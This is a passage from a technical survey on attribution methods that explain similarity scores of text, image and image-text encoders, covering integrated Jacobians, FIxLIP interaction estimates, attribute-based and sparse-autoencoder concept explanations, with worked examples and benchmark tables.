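The strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, which suggests that a few matches explain most of it. But the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so the figure was far from 77% for many sentence pairs. It could be negative or exceed 100% because positive and negative attributions cancel in the total. For example, if four token pairs have attributions of 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, the score is 0.8, but the strongest two add up to 1.4.

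Möller and colleagues had to include 78% of the token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points, and 92% to bring it below 2. A picture of the ten brightest links can therefore be correct about each link and still mislead readers about why the total is high or low.

Nouns and verbs were prominent among the strongest word pairs, though this may partly reflect how common they are. Another kind of test supports the finding for nouns. In a 2023 study described by Opitz and colleagues, Nikolaev and Padó built sentences with controlled words and grammar and found that similarity scores depended more on whether two sentences shared their nouns than on whether they shared a predicate.

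All of these encoders date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Whether encoders ignore negation

In one of the examples from 2023, S-MPNet matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, as a reader would hope. Larger tests have been less encouraging. Opitz and colleagues cite several studies, including later work with integrated Jacobians, as evidence that text encoders do not account sufficiently for negation. In one, by Weller and colleagues, most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. Qwen3 and Jina, the newer retrievers discussed earlier, were also close to chance.

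An encoder can retain the word "not" even when it ranks poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts a text encoder's embedding of a concept from its embedding of "not" plus the concept. The difference had about 31% of the length of an embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. Given one random image that contains the concept and one that does not, the difference vector ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

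However, the score changed very little, falling by 0.017 on average for images with the concept and rising by 0.008 for images without it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* concludes that the embedding contains the negation but that comparing embeddings makes poor use of it. A pale cell for "not" therefore shows that the word had little effect on this score, though the encoder may still have represented it.

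*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) measured the share of a gradient-based attribution that went to the negation in a prompt about pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The share rose from 0.107 to 0.127 after training on image-text pairs with opposite meanings, which the paper takes as a sign of better understanding. However, the rise is small, and a larger share shows that the negation affects the score more, but not that it affects it in the right direction.

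### Linking words to patches in CLIP

Moeller, also the first author of the 2023 paper, and colleagues extended the method to encoders with different weights. The derivation stays the same because it doesn't require the two encoders to be equal. For CLIP, the method gives one number for every combination of an image patch and a caption token. An image of 14 × 14 patches and a caption of 10 tokens produce 1,960 numbers, arranged in a 14 × 14 × 10 array.

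The same calculation gives two views: adding up the layers of the block for a selected word or phrase gives a heat map over the image, and adding up the patches of a selected region gives a number for each word. The method also compares two images or two captions by using one encoder twice.

Moeller and colleagues used the approximate version, with 50 steps, at the second-to-last layer of each encoder, where it needs fewer computing resources than at the input.

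### The pointing game

Researchers often check such a heat map with the pointing game, which uses images where people have drawn a box around each object. The map for the word "dog" is a hit if its brightest patch lies inside the dog's box, and accuracy is the share of maps that are hits. A second measure, energy, is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the positive attributions are 0.06 and 0.03 for two patches inside the box and 0.03 for one outside, the map is a hit and its energy is 0.09/0.12 = 75%.

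The game needs no brightness threshold, unlike the tests with overlapping boxes for birds. But it is easier to score well on large objects, because even a uniform map puts more of its energy into a large box. Moeller and colleagues included only objects that were the only one of their kind in the image and had a box larger than one patch. This gave about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another collection of photographs.

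For OpenAI's CLIP, the table adds to the COCO accuracy reported earlier, which was 79.0% for integrated Jacobians. Energy is given as the median:

| Method | Energy, COCO | Energy, Flickr30k | Accuracy, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products in the output layer | 18.1% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Dot products in the second-last layer | 29.8% | 29.5% | 37.4% |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9% | 25.8% | 33.1% |
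| Interaction-CAM | 38.6% | 33.5% | 51.4% |
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3% | 64.4% | 72.1% |

Interaction-CAM uses the same formula with a single step and a baseline of zeros. At the input layer, it would be Hessian×Product. The gap between the last two rows therefore shows how much the averaging and the choice of baseline matter in a real encoder, and corresponds to the difference between 144 and 36 in the worked example.

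InteractionLIME masks both inputs and fits a table of weights to the resulting scores, with one weight for each patch-token pair. It found the important words about as well as integrated Jacobians did. When Moeller and colleagues deleted words in order of attribution, the area under the score curve was 1.07 for InteractionLIME and 1.06 for integrated Jacobians, where lower is better. On another CLIP model, InteractionLIME was slightly better, with 4.05 against 4.32. For image patches, it was barely better than a random order on OpenAI's model.

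Moeller and colleagues suspect that the masking method had too few masks for the number of patches. With about 200 patches and 10 tokens, it has to estimate 2,000 weights, and they gave it 1,000 masked pairs. They also had to rebuild the method from its description, so the result is weak evidence of how well masking could work with more masked pairs.

### Poor maps and poor models

A low score in the pointing game may mean either that the attribution is wrong or that it correctly shows the encoder never linked the word to the object. Every method explained the same encoder, so comparing their scores tests the attributions. Differences in score between encoders depend more on whether each encoder linked the words to the objects.

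Five openly available versions of CLIP, trained on other collections of images and captions, reached 52% to 63% accuracy on COCO. After extra training on COCO captions, with the usual objective and no boxes, they reached 67% to 83%. The gains were uneven across objects. Before the extra training, the average energy of the model trained on the LAION collection was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards.

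Changing the caption gives more direct evidence that the attributions reflect the encoder's behavior. Moeller and colleagues took 100 image-caption pairs from COCO and replaced one object in each caption with a plausible but absent one. The similarity score and the attribution between the object word and the original object's bounding box each fell in about 95% of cases. In a larger set of captions built from a template, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. An edited caption is still an ordinary caption, so this test avoids the unnatural inputs that masking creates.

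Moeller and colleagues also measured the attribution between one object's word and another object's box. It was negative in 65.6% of cases, while the attribution between a word and its own box was positive in 97.1%. They conclude that CLIP penalises mismatches rather than just ignoring them.

Part of that penalty may come from the cosine. Suppose the first embedding entry stands for dogs and the second for balls, and both the image and the caption have the embedding (1, 1). Their cosine is 1. Removing either the ball from the image or "dog" from the caption lowers it to 0.71. Removing both leaves the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The double difference for the ball and "dog" is therefore 1 − 0.71 − 0.71 + 0 = −0.42, although this encoder has learned nothing about mismatches. It is negative because the cosine scales each embedding to a fixed length, so adding the ball to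 the image shrinks the entry for dogs. Repeating the count with the lengths held constant would show how much of the 65.6% remains.

To study the failures, Moeller and colleagues collected the cases with an energy below 0.2, about 200 for each of three models, and sorted them by hand into five groups:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- maps that spill over the edge of the box
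- objects that are partly hidden
- objects that the model misidentified
- difficult or unusual scenes

The first group made up about half of the failures in every model. When a caption mentions a tennis racket, for example, the court is good evidence that the caption fits, and CLIP's training doesn't force it to distinguish the racket from the court. A map that highlights the court fails the pointing game but may describe the encoder accurately.

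As described earlier, the attributions cover only patch-word pairs, so they also poorly predict how masking changes the score. Baniecki and colleagues used several kinds of explanation to predict CLIP's scores for randomly masked image-text pairs. Predictions from the methods other than their own, including this one, had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the actual scores.

### Comparing the attributions with human gaze

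The most recent application uses the attributions to model human gaze. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) revisits a well-known 1999 experiment. People who heard "the boy will eat" while looking at a scene looked at the cake before anyone had mentioned it. After "the boy will move", they looked at several movable objects.

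Shankar and colleagues applied integrated Jacobians to the original 18 pictures with four CLIP models. They added up each object's attributions over the words so far, set negative totals to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They then compared the cake's share with the average share of the other objects. Before the noun, this gap was 0.27 larger with verbs like "eat" than with verbs like "move". Once the noun was included, the difference shrank to 0.03. When they used only a text encoder to compare the sentence with the objects' names, they found only a weak trend.

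The match with human gaze is striking because the models learned only to pair finished captions with images. It is weaker evidence that the attributions describe the network, since an explanation can resemble human attention without doing so. Shankar and colleagues left out a fifth model, whose attributions to the target were negative as soon as the verb appeared. They also discarded negative values in general as unreliable, which fits poorly with the view that these values are CLIP's penalty for mismatches.

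The timing poses a further difficulty. Shankar and colleagues encoded each complete sentence once, relying on the fact that a token's vector in CLIP depends only on earlier words. But CLIP takes the caption's embedding from the end of the text, after processing "cake", so the derivative that links "eat" to that embedding can depend on the later word. Encoding the caption only as far as "eat" would remove this doubt.

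## Estimating interactions between image patches and words by masking both

Integrated Jacobians require the encoder's derivatives, which are unavailable to someone who can only query the model. FIxLIP, the masking method of Baniecki and colleagues, needs only similarity scores. It hides random patches of the image and random words of the caption, records the score of each masked pair, and fits a simple formula to the results. Unlike integrated Jacobians, the formula includes terms for single patches and words, and for pairs within the image or within the caption.

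### Patches and words as players in a game

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. In FIxLIP, the players are the image patches and words, a team is any subset of them left visible, and its winnings are the similarity score when the rest are masked.

Suppose a patch shows a yellow hydrant and the caption contains "yellow" and "hydrant". The three parts score 0.30 together, and every smaller selection scores 0. The patch raises the score only if both words are already visible. Its Shapley value is its average effect over every order of adding the parts. The patch comes last in a third of the orders, so the value is 0.10. Its Banzhaf value is its average effect over every selection of the other parts. Both words are visible in one of the four selections, so the value is 0.075.

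The two words get the same values as the patch. The three Shapley values add up to 0.30, while the Banzhaf values add up to 0.225, so Banzhaf values do not satisfy completeness.

Both ideas extend to pairs if we average the double difference instead of the effect of a single part. For the patch and "hydrant", the double difference is 0.30 when "yellow" is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so their Banzhaf interaction is the average, 0.15.

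### The fitted formula

FIxLIP approximates the score of any masked pair by

score ≈ constant + the terms of all visible parts + the terms of all visible pairs of parts.

With one patch and one word, there are only four possible masks:

| | Word hidden | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Patch hidden | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Patch visible | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The constant is the score with both hidden, 0.10. The patch's own term is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 and the word's is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The interaction between the patch and the word is the double difference, 0.32 − 0.12 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.15, so it accounts for most of the rise from 0.10 to 0.32.

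To draw an ordinary heat map, FIxLIP converts the terms into one value per part. It takes the part's own term and adds its interactions multiplied by p, the chance that any given part stays visible. At p = 0.5 the results are Banzhaf values, which are 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.095 for the patch and 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125 for the word.

Four scores determine four terms exactly. With more parts there are far more masks than terms, so the formula can only approximate the scores. FIxLIP chooses the terms by weighted least squares, which minimises the weighted average of the squared errors across masks. A mask's weight is the probability of drawing it when each part stays visible with probability p, so drawing masks this way applies the weights automatically.

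For the image, Baniecki and colleagues replace hidden patches with zeros after normalisation, which amounts to filling them with an average colour. For the caption, they make the text encoder ignore the hidden tokens. They keep the markers at the start and end of the caption.

### Choosing how much to hide

At p = 0.5, every mask has the same weight. At p = 0.3, an image of 49 patches keeps about 15 and a caption of ten words keeps about three, so the masked inputs bear little resemblance to the encoder's training data. At p = 0.7, about 34 patches and seven words remain. Baniecki and colleagues recommend a higher p because it keeps the inputs closer to the training data.

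The hydrant example shows a second effect. Its score depends on three parts at once, which a formula with only single parts and pairs cannot reproduce:

| Selection | True score | Formula fitted at p = 0.5 | Formula fitted at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Everything visible | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Raising p makes the formula more accurate near the original input and less accurate for inputs that are almost empty. Tests on CLIP showed the same pattern, with p = 0.7 more faithful than p = 0.3 until half of the input was missing, and less faithful beyond that.

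The table also shows that the fitted terms need not add up to the original score. The Shapley version of the formula avoids this. It uses the index from *Faith-Shap* (2022), which gives infinite weight to the empty and full inputs, so the fit must reproduce their scores exactly.

A very high p would cause a different problem, because estimating an interaction requires some masks in which both parts are missing. Both are missing in 25% of masks at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.7 and only 1% at p = 0.9.

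### A million scores from two thousand encoder runs

Because the image and text encoders run separately, as described earlier, FIxLIP can encode m masked images and m masked captions once each, then compare every image with every caption. This gives m² scores from only 2m encoder runs.

This works because each part is shown or hidden independently of the others, so FIxLIP can draw the image masks and caption masks separately. Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible parts, and Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether those weights can be split between image and caption in this way. That is a practical reason to use Banzhaf interactions even though they lack completeness.

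A million scores of this kind carry less information than a million independent ones, because each masked image appears in a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting uncertainty in the formula's estimated error. With a thousand masks on each side, the scores are worth between 500 and a million independent ones, depending on the pair.

On SigLIP-2, a newer image-text encoder from Google, the shortcut made running the model more than 20 times faster. Computing the whole explanation was only about five times faster, because drawing masks and fitting the formula also take time. In their main experiments, Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million scores per explanation for the Banzhaf version and about 131,000 for the Shapley version, and the two had similar running times.

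### Too many pairs to estimate

An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 link a patch to a token. FIxLIP can reduce the number of pairs it estimates in two ways. It can estimate only the pairs that link a patch to a token, as Baniecki and colleagues do for the pointing test on larger models. It can also first compute a quick-to-compute value for each patch and token, then keep the 72 with the largest absolute values. For this image and caption, that means 62 patches and 10 tokens, with 2,556 pairs.

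The second shortcut can discard a part that matters. Suppose a patch has no effect of its own but has an interaction of 0.10 with one word and −0.10 with another. Its single value is zero, so the filter removes the patch and both interactions from the explanation.

Even after filtering, the formula has 2,629 unknown terms, including the constant and the terms for single parts. A regression on 1,000 masked pairs can't determine them all, and having too few masked pairs may also have limited InteractionLIME's performance.

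Thies, Baniecki and colleagues replace the regression with an ensemble of decision trees in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). They train the trees to predict the score from a list of which parts are visible, then calculate the trees' own interactions exactly. Two parts can interact only if they occur on the same path through a tree, so most interactions are zero and the trees need fewer examples.

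They tested this on 200 image-caption pairs and two CLIP models, using 1,000 to 100,000 masked pairs per explanation. The trees gave better insertion and deletion results than the original regression in about the same time. Adding a correction for the trees' errors took about ten times as long and did not help. Thies and colleagues recommend that correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 parts. The tree method is most useful for a model that returns only one score per query, because the user then can't combine stored embeddings to get m² scores.

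### Insertion and deletion with interactions

Ordinary insertion and deletion tests add or remove parts in a fixed order of importance. When parts interact, no single order can be relied on to give the best set of every size. Suppose part A adds 0.3 to the score wherever it appears, while B and C add 0.1 each and a further 0.5 when both are visible. The best single part is A, with 0.3, but the best pair is B and C, with 0.7. No fixed order can produce both, because the best pair doesn't include A.

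Baniecki and colleagues therefore use the explanation to make a new selection for each number of parts. They find the selections with the highest and lowest predicted scores, run the encoder on both and record the difference in score. Adding up these differences gives the area between the insertion and deletion curves. Checking every selection would take too long, so they use a greedy search that builds each selection one part at a time.

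They ran this test on 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, where FIxLIP did better than the one-sided methods and the integrated Jacobians of Moeller and colleagues. It also found parts whose removal raised the score. In a photograph of a man and a child smiling in a restaurant, FIxLIP selected their faces for masking and kept the words "man", "child" and "smiling", which lowered the score below that of a completely masked pair. A ranking of single parts would not find this combination, because the low score depends on keeping the words while removing the patches that match them.

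The comparison somewhat favours FIxLIP because the test masks inputs the same way the method does. The 1,000 pairs were also those that each CLIP model scored highest, so the results may not hold for poor matches.

A related test measures how well each formula predicts the scores of new random masks. As expected, each version of FIxLIP did best on masks drawn with its own p. But the version fitted at p = 0.7 did much better on masks drawn at 0.3 than the version fitted at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7. This supports using a high p when one doesn't know in advance how much of the input will be missing.

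### The pointing test with several objects

In the test with four photographs joined into one picture, the correct links are the positive ones between a word and its own photograph and the negative ones between the word and the other photographs. Baniecki and colleagues add up the absolute values of the correct links and divide by the same sum for all links. For example, suppose the positive links of the word "cat" add up to 0.06 in the cat's photograph and 0.01 in the other three, and its negative links add up to −0.01 and −0.02. The result is (0.06 + 0.02)/0.10 = 0.8.

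The figure of 0.25 for a random explanation is right if all its numbers are positive, because a quarter of them fall in the correct photograph. If the random numbers could also be negative, the score would be about 0.5, which is a fairer baseline for methods that produce negative links.

On the CLIP model with 7 × 7 patches, FIxLIP with p = 0.7 scored 0.83 with one object and 0.85 with four, compared with the 0.73 and 0.92 given earlier for integrated Jacobians. So FIxLIP was better at predicting masked scores, while integrated Jacobians were better at linking words to the right objects when there were several. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the latter advantage to integrated Jacobians estimating only links between image and caption.

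No value of p was best in every test. On the CLIP model with 14 × 14 patches, Baniecki and colleagues got 0.81 for four objects with p = 0.5 and 0.78 with p = 0.7. Integrated Jacobians reached 0.87 but ran out of memory on this model when captions were longer than 24 tokens, as they often are in COCO.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* repeats the test with a method that masks only the caption. It computes a one-sided heat map of the image for every selection of visible words. Each link is then the word's average effect on a patch's value in that map, calculated as a Shapley value. With at most four object words there are few selections to try, so the calculation is exact. The table gives the results for heat maps based on a transformer's attention weights:

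| Method | CLIP, one object | CLIP, four objects | MetaCLIP-2, one object | MetaCLIP-2, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Attention map with masked words | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Masking the words turned a one-sided method that failed with four objects into one that matched or beat the methods designed for pairs. However, the resulting method requires access to the network's attention weights. The number of word selections also doubles with every extra word, so for long captions the calculation would have to use a sample of them.

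In all these results, negative links to the wrong photographs count as correct, but the cosine can produce such links by itself, as in the earlier example with the dog and the ball.

### Comparing CLIP with SigLIP-2

FIxLIP treats the model as a function from masked inputs to scores, so it can compare encoders with different designs. Baniecki and colleagues ran the pointing test on CLIP, SigLIP-2 and its predecessor, SigLIP. Among the models with large patches, SigLIP-2 scored 0.89 to 0.90, depending on the number of objects, and CLIP 0.81 to 0.85. Among the models with smaller patches, SigLIP-2 scored 0.86 to 0.88 and CLIP 0.81 to 0.82. For the largest models, they compared only SigLIP and SigLIP-2, and both scored between 0.80 and 0.85.

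Baniecki and colleagues conclude that links between image and caption explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than CLIP. But they used the same explanation method for both models, so the results fit equally well with SigLIP-2 being better at connecting words to objects. They also tested the models on slightly different pictures, leaving out goldfish and iPods for the SigLIP models, whose tokenizer splits those names into several tokens.

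Explaining a single pair can show what its high score depends on. For one photograph, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar", so the score was high partly because of the similar spelling.

### Grouping words in medical captions

The tokenizer's splits are a bigger problem for medical terms. BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on scientific images and their captions, receives "saddle embolus" (a blood clot lodged where an artery divides) as "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP would mask these fragments separately and estimate each one's interactions with the image patches.

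In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) group the fragments before masking. They use a grammar parser to find which words depend on which, then join each head word to its modifiers. "Saddle embolus" becomes one player, visible or hidden as a whole. They also tried simpler groupings, by whole words and by noun phrases.

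They tested the groupings on captioned radiology images. For captions of fewer than ten words, grouping by grammar gave an area between the insertion and deletion curves of 0.79, versus 0.73 for separate tokens. This gap is small compared with the variation between captions, which was ±0.41 and ±0.34 respectively. The formula's predictions had a median rank correlation of nearly 0.9 with the encoder's scores when the players were noun phrases or grammatical groups.

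For captions of more than 30 words, the results depend on the measure. Separate tokens did slightly better on insertion and deletion, while grouping did much better on adjusted R², which measures how well a formula fits, with a penalty for each term. Treating tokens separately gave more than 70 players and grouping them by grammar gave fewer than 15, so the penalty favoured grouping. Rymarski and colleagues suspect that 50,000 masked pairs were too few for separate tokens. Grouping therefore makes long captions easier to read and to estimate, but the evidence that it describes the encoder more accurately comes mainly from short captions.

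Grouping also hides detail. If "the right kidney" is one unit, a strong link to the correct kidney doesn't show whether the encoder used the word "right". Changing the word tests this more directly. Rymarski and colleagues swapped left and right in the caption of a breast image, and the explanations suggested that BiomedCLIP could tell the two sides apart, probably by their position in the image. The parser had separated "breast" from "nodule", so this test could not show how the encoder treated them as a unit.

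In another test, turning an image upside down lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.31. The strongest links moved from the anatomy to the printed numbers, which suggests that BiomedCLIP recognises organs only in their usual orientation. In the breast image, an arrow pointing to the nodule had stronger links to the caption than the nodule did. Rymarski and colleagues warn that the model may rely on such annotations instead of the disease. Their examples cover only a few images, but anyone can test another by erasing the arrow and recomputing the score.

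## Explaining a score through named properties

A link between a word and an image patch shows what matched, but only because one input is a caption. For two photographs, even a perfect table of patches shows only where the match is. *Why do These Match?* gives the example of a similarity model for fashion that matches a necklace with a ring. The necklace is the only object in its photograph, so a heat map that highlights it is correct but uninformative. It does not show that the two pieces match because their colours are similar.

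### Attributes learned from labels

SANE, the method from that paper, adds a word such as "golden" or "striped" to the heat map. It chooses the word from a fixed list of attributes that people labelled in the training images, 205 for clothes and 85 for animals.

A separate network predicts which attributes a photograph has and produces a coarse map of where each one appears. During training, SANE also computes heat maps of the photograph's similarity to several partners. For each heat map, it finds the labelled attribute whose map fits best, then trains the network to bring the two maps closer. This assumes that at least one labelled attribute can explain each match.

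SANE also estimates which attributes the similarity model responds to in general. For each attribute, it trains a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images with the attribute from those of images without it. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a concept activation vector. It is a type of concept direction, which is a direction in embedding space that corresponds to a recognisable property. SANE then measures how often a small step in that direction increases the model's output, and uses the result as a prior, a general estimate of how useful the attribute is as an explanation.

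To explain a pair, SANE ranks the attributes by a weighted sum of the network's confidence, the fit between the two maps, and the prior. Suppose the weights are equal and one image shows a necklace. If "metallic" has a confidence of 0.5, a fit of 0.4 and a prior of 0.3, its average is 0.4. If "golden" has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, its average is 0.6. SANE would choose "golden", although "metallic" has the higher confidence. The choice can also depend on which image SANE explains. It may choose "golden" for the necklace and "contains black" for the ring it is matched with.

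### Inserting and deleting an attribute

If the chosen attribute matters, removing it should lower the score. This is easy to test with colours because they are easy to edit. In one example, recolouring a white dress sharply lowered its score with a pair of trousers, unless the new colour was black, the attribute SANE had chosen for the trousers.

Most attributes are harder to edit. To delete "striped", the test instead finds photographs without stripes that resemble the original in their other attributes, and averages the scores of several such substitutes. To insert an attribute, it finds substitutes that have one the original lacks. The table shows the relative change in the score, in percent:

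| How the attribute was chosen | Clothes: insertion | Clothes: deletion | Animals: insertion | Animals: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.3 | −6.3 | 2.1 | −8.5 |
| Prior alone | 28.0 | −8.5 | 3.4 | −22.0 |
| SANE without the prior | 27.1 | −10.9 | 6.0 | −10.7 |
| Full SANE | 31.5 | −11.8 | 6.2 | −24.1 |

Full SANE had the largest effect in every column. But on clothes, inserting a random attribute already raised the score by 25.3%, so most of full SANE's 31.5% increase probably comes from swapping one photograph for another. On animals, the prior alone produced nearly all of the deletion effect. The prior ranks the attributes in the same order for every pair, so this result shows which attributes the model relies on in general but reveals much less about why two particular animals matched.

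*Sim2Word* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains face similarity with a heat map and a set of attribute words. In the paper's example, the most characteristic attribute is a pointy nose. Sim2Word measures an attribute's effect by masking the image, but Roberts and colleagues point out that masking one property can hide another. A mask over the nose, for instance, hides its size and skin tone as well as its shape.

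### Concepts found without labels

Roberts and colleagues remove properties from the embedding instead of the image, and they don't need a list of attributes. They find concept directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild every embedding from a shared dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. An embedding a then becomes approximately

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …,

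where each v is a direction from the dictionary and each u is a coefficient that measures how strongly the image shows that concept. Most coefficients are zero. This sparsity encourages each direction to stand for one recognisable property, because the network can't spread every property over the whole dictionary.

To remove concept k from an embedding, one subtracts its term, u_k v_k. Roberts and colleagues do this to each embedding in turn and add the two changes in score:

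importance of k = [s(a, b) − s(a without k, b)] + [s(a, b) − s(a, b without k)].

Suppose the dictionary has two directions, (1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1) for a collar. Shirt A has the embedding (3, 1), shirt B has (2, 2), and their dot product is 8.

| Concept | Score after removal from A | Score after removal from B | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Collar | 6 | 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

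The importances add up to 16, twice the score. Roberts and colleagues prove that this holds for any dot product if the dictionary rebuilds both embeddings exactly. As with masking, it does not hold for the cosine. The cosine of the two shirts is 0.89, and the importances are 0.77 for stripes and 0.13 for the collar. They add up to 0.90, which is about equal to the cosine rather than twice it.

A concept can be important even if only one image in the pair has it. Roberts and colleagues removed the truck concept from one image's embedding and found that the image became less similar to an image with a car, presumably because both vehicles have wheels and windows. Suppose a truck image has the embedding (1, 0), which is the direction for trucks, and a car image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction for cars. Their dot product is 0.6, and each concept has an importance of 0.6.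 A reader could wrongly conclude that both images contain both vehicles. A pair attribution between concepts would show that the truck had matched the car. The importances give only the row and column totals of that attribution, so they have the same limitation as one-sided heat maps.

### Testing the concept directions

Roberts and colleagues needed images whose concepts they knew, so they used Multi-CIFAR-10 Collage, the dataset of four-picture collages from their masking comparison. Its pictures come from ten classes, such as birds and cars. The researchers trained dictionaries of ten directions and matched each direction to a class. They used six encoders: ResNet50, ConvNeXt, ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP.

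One test exchanged concepts between two embeddings. If one collage had a truck where the other had a bird, the test removed the truck from the first embedding and added the bird, then did the reverse to the second. Each embedding should roughly become the other, which would leave their similarity unchanged. For cosine similarity, the median change was within 10% of the original score, even when the two collages had six unshared pictures between them.

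Directions with no effect on the score would also pass that test, but when Roberts and colleagues removed shared concepts from one embedding of a pair, the cosine fell in 91% to 95% of pairs. The average drop ranged from 7% for collages with the same pictures to 21% for collages with six unshared pictures.

The advantage over pixel masking, reported earlier for DINOv2, held for all six encoders. The gap was smallest for ConvNeXt (0.92, against 1.08 for the best fill) and largest for ViT (0.76 against 1.22).

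The result also held on VITON-HD, a collection of photographs of tops, but only with dictionaries of about 200 concepts or more. Here, the masking methods covered the 10% of pixels that activated the concept most. Larger dictionaries divide an image into finer concepts, so removing a single concept changes the embedding less. Part of the advantage may therefore come from making a smaller change, since a removal that changed nothing would rank best in this comparison.

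Roberts and colleagues also tested whether a linear regression could predict the similarity score from the list of importances. They used 3,000 pairs, 80% of them for fitting, and 1,500 concepts for their own method. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score:

| Explanation | Cosine | Negative Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing concepts from the embedding | 0.94 | 0.87 |
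| Multiplying the two images' coefficients | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Blurring concepts in the image | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Image gradients | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Concept removal did best, but the way it calculates importances partly guarantees a high R². With a dot product and an exact dictionary, half the sum of the importances equals the score. The test therefore shows that the importances retain the information in the score, but not that each concept has received the right share.

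With 2,000 concepts, R² fell to −14.8 for the cosine and −230 for the distance. The regression fit 2,000 weights to 2,400 pairs, so overfitting is a more likely cause than a sudden failure of the explanations. Anyone who repeats the test with a large dictionary will need many more pairs.

### Explaining groups of images

Averaging each property's importance over every pair in a group shows what the group's members have in common. If stripes have importances of 12, 8 and 4 for the three pairs among three shirts, their importance for the group is 8. For a search, the average covers only the pairs that include the query.

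Roberts and colleagues tried this on VITON-HD with DINOv3, without labels for any of the properties below. With a striped long-sleeved shirt as the query, they found a group of similar garments whose main concepts were the neckline, stripes and contrast with the background. A random sample from the group consisted of striped T-shirts. Another group was dissimilar to the query mainly because its T-shirts had a printed design on the front.

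The lists of importances also allow a new kind of search. Given a matching pair of garments, one can look for other pairs with a similar list, and so a similar reason for matching. In one example, this search returned striped shirts, while a search for pairs with a similar cosine returned plain ones. Roberts and colleagues show only four such examples, so it's unclear how often the search succeeds.

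For text search, *Xetrieval*, mentioned earlier, takes a related approach.

### Decoding a change in the embedding into an image

Roberts and colleagues note that nobody knows what an embedding looks like as an image after they remove a concept from it, and they suggest using an image generator to find out. In *Explanation of Siamese Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov (2020) had already built a simple version of this for small black-and-white images.

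Their method trains an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The training pushes the code towards the Siamese network's embedding of the same image, so the decoder learns to turn embeddings into pictures. For handwritten digits, the code has 26 entries. Twenty approximate the embedding, and the other six hold extra detail the decoder needs.

To explain why two images match, the method selects the embedding entries whose values are closest in the two images. It moves them by small random amounts towards the other image's values, decodes the result and averages the changes in each pixel. To explain why two images differ, it selects the entries whose values differ most and moves them further apart. An earlier version, *An explanation method for Siamese neural networks* (2019), compared an image with a typical embedding of its class instead of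 with a second image.

For two triangles, the changes appeared first at the corners. For a 7 and a 9, they appeared in the parts that distinguish the digits and mostly left out the slanting stroke both digits share. The maps depended on how many entries the method changed, and Utkin and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing that number.

Selecting the closest entries has the same weakness as SFAM's channel weights, since it can pick entries that are zero in both images. The picture also depends on what the decoder has learned to draw, so a poor decoder can put a change in the wrong place. The method still produces a heat map, so a person has to recognise and name the corners.

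### Reserving parts of the embedding for named aspects

One can train an encoder to keep properties in known places in its embedding, instead of searching for them after training. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, did this for sentences with an encoder called S³BERT. They divided its 384-entry embedding into 15 sub-embeddings of 16 entries each and a residual of 144 entries for everything else. Each sub-embedding represents one aspect, such as negation or quantity.

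The training target for each aspect comes from graphs of sentence meaning, which include who did what to whom. A program compares the graphs of two sentences and scores their agreement on, for example, negation. Training then brings the cosine of the two negation sub-embeddings close to that score. A second objective keeps the cosine of the full embeddings close to the value the original encoder gives. The graphs are needed only during training.

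This did not reduce accuracy. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, the rank correlation with human ratings was 83.7 (multiplied by 100), compared with 83.1 for the original encoder. Without the second objective, the correlation fell to 51.7. However, Opitz and Frank retrained the encoder's last two layers, so the sub-embeddings explain the new encoder's scores, not the original's.

Some sub-embeddings follow their aspect much better than others. The table gives the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the cosine and the graph score:

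| Aspect | Full original embedding | S³BERT sub-embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 11.5 | 74.6 |
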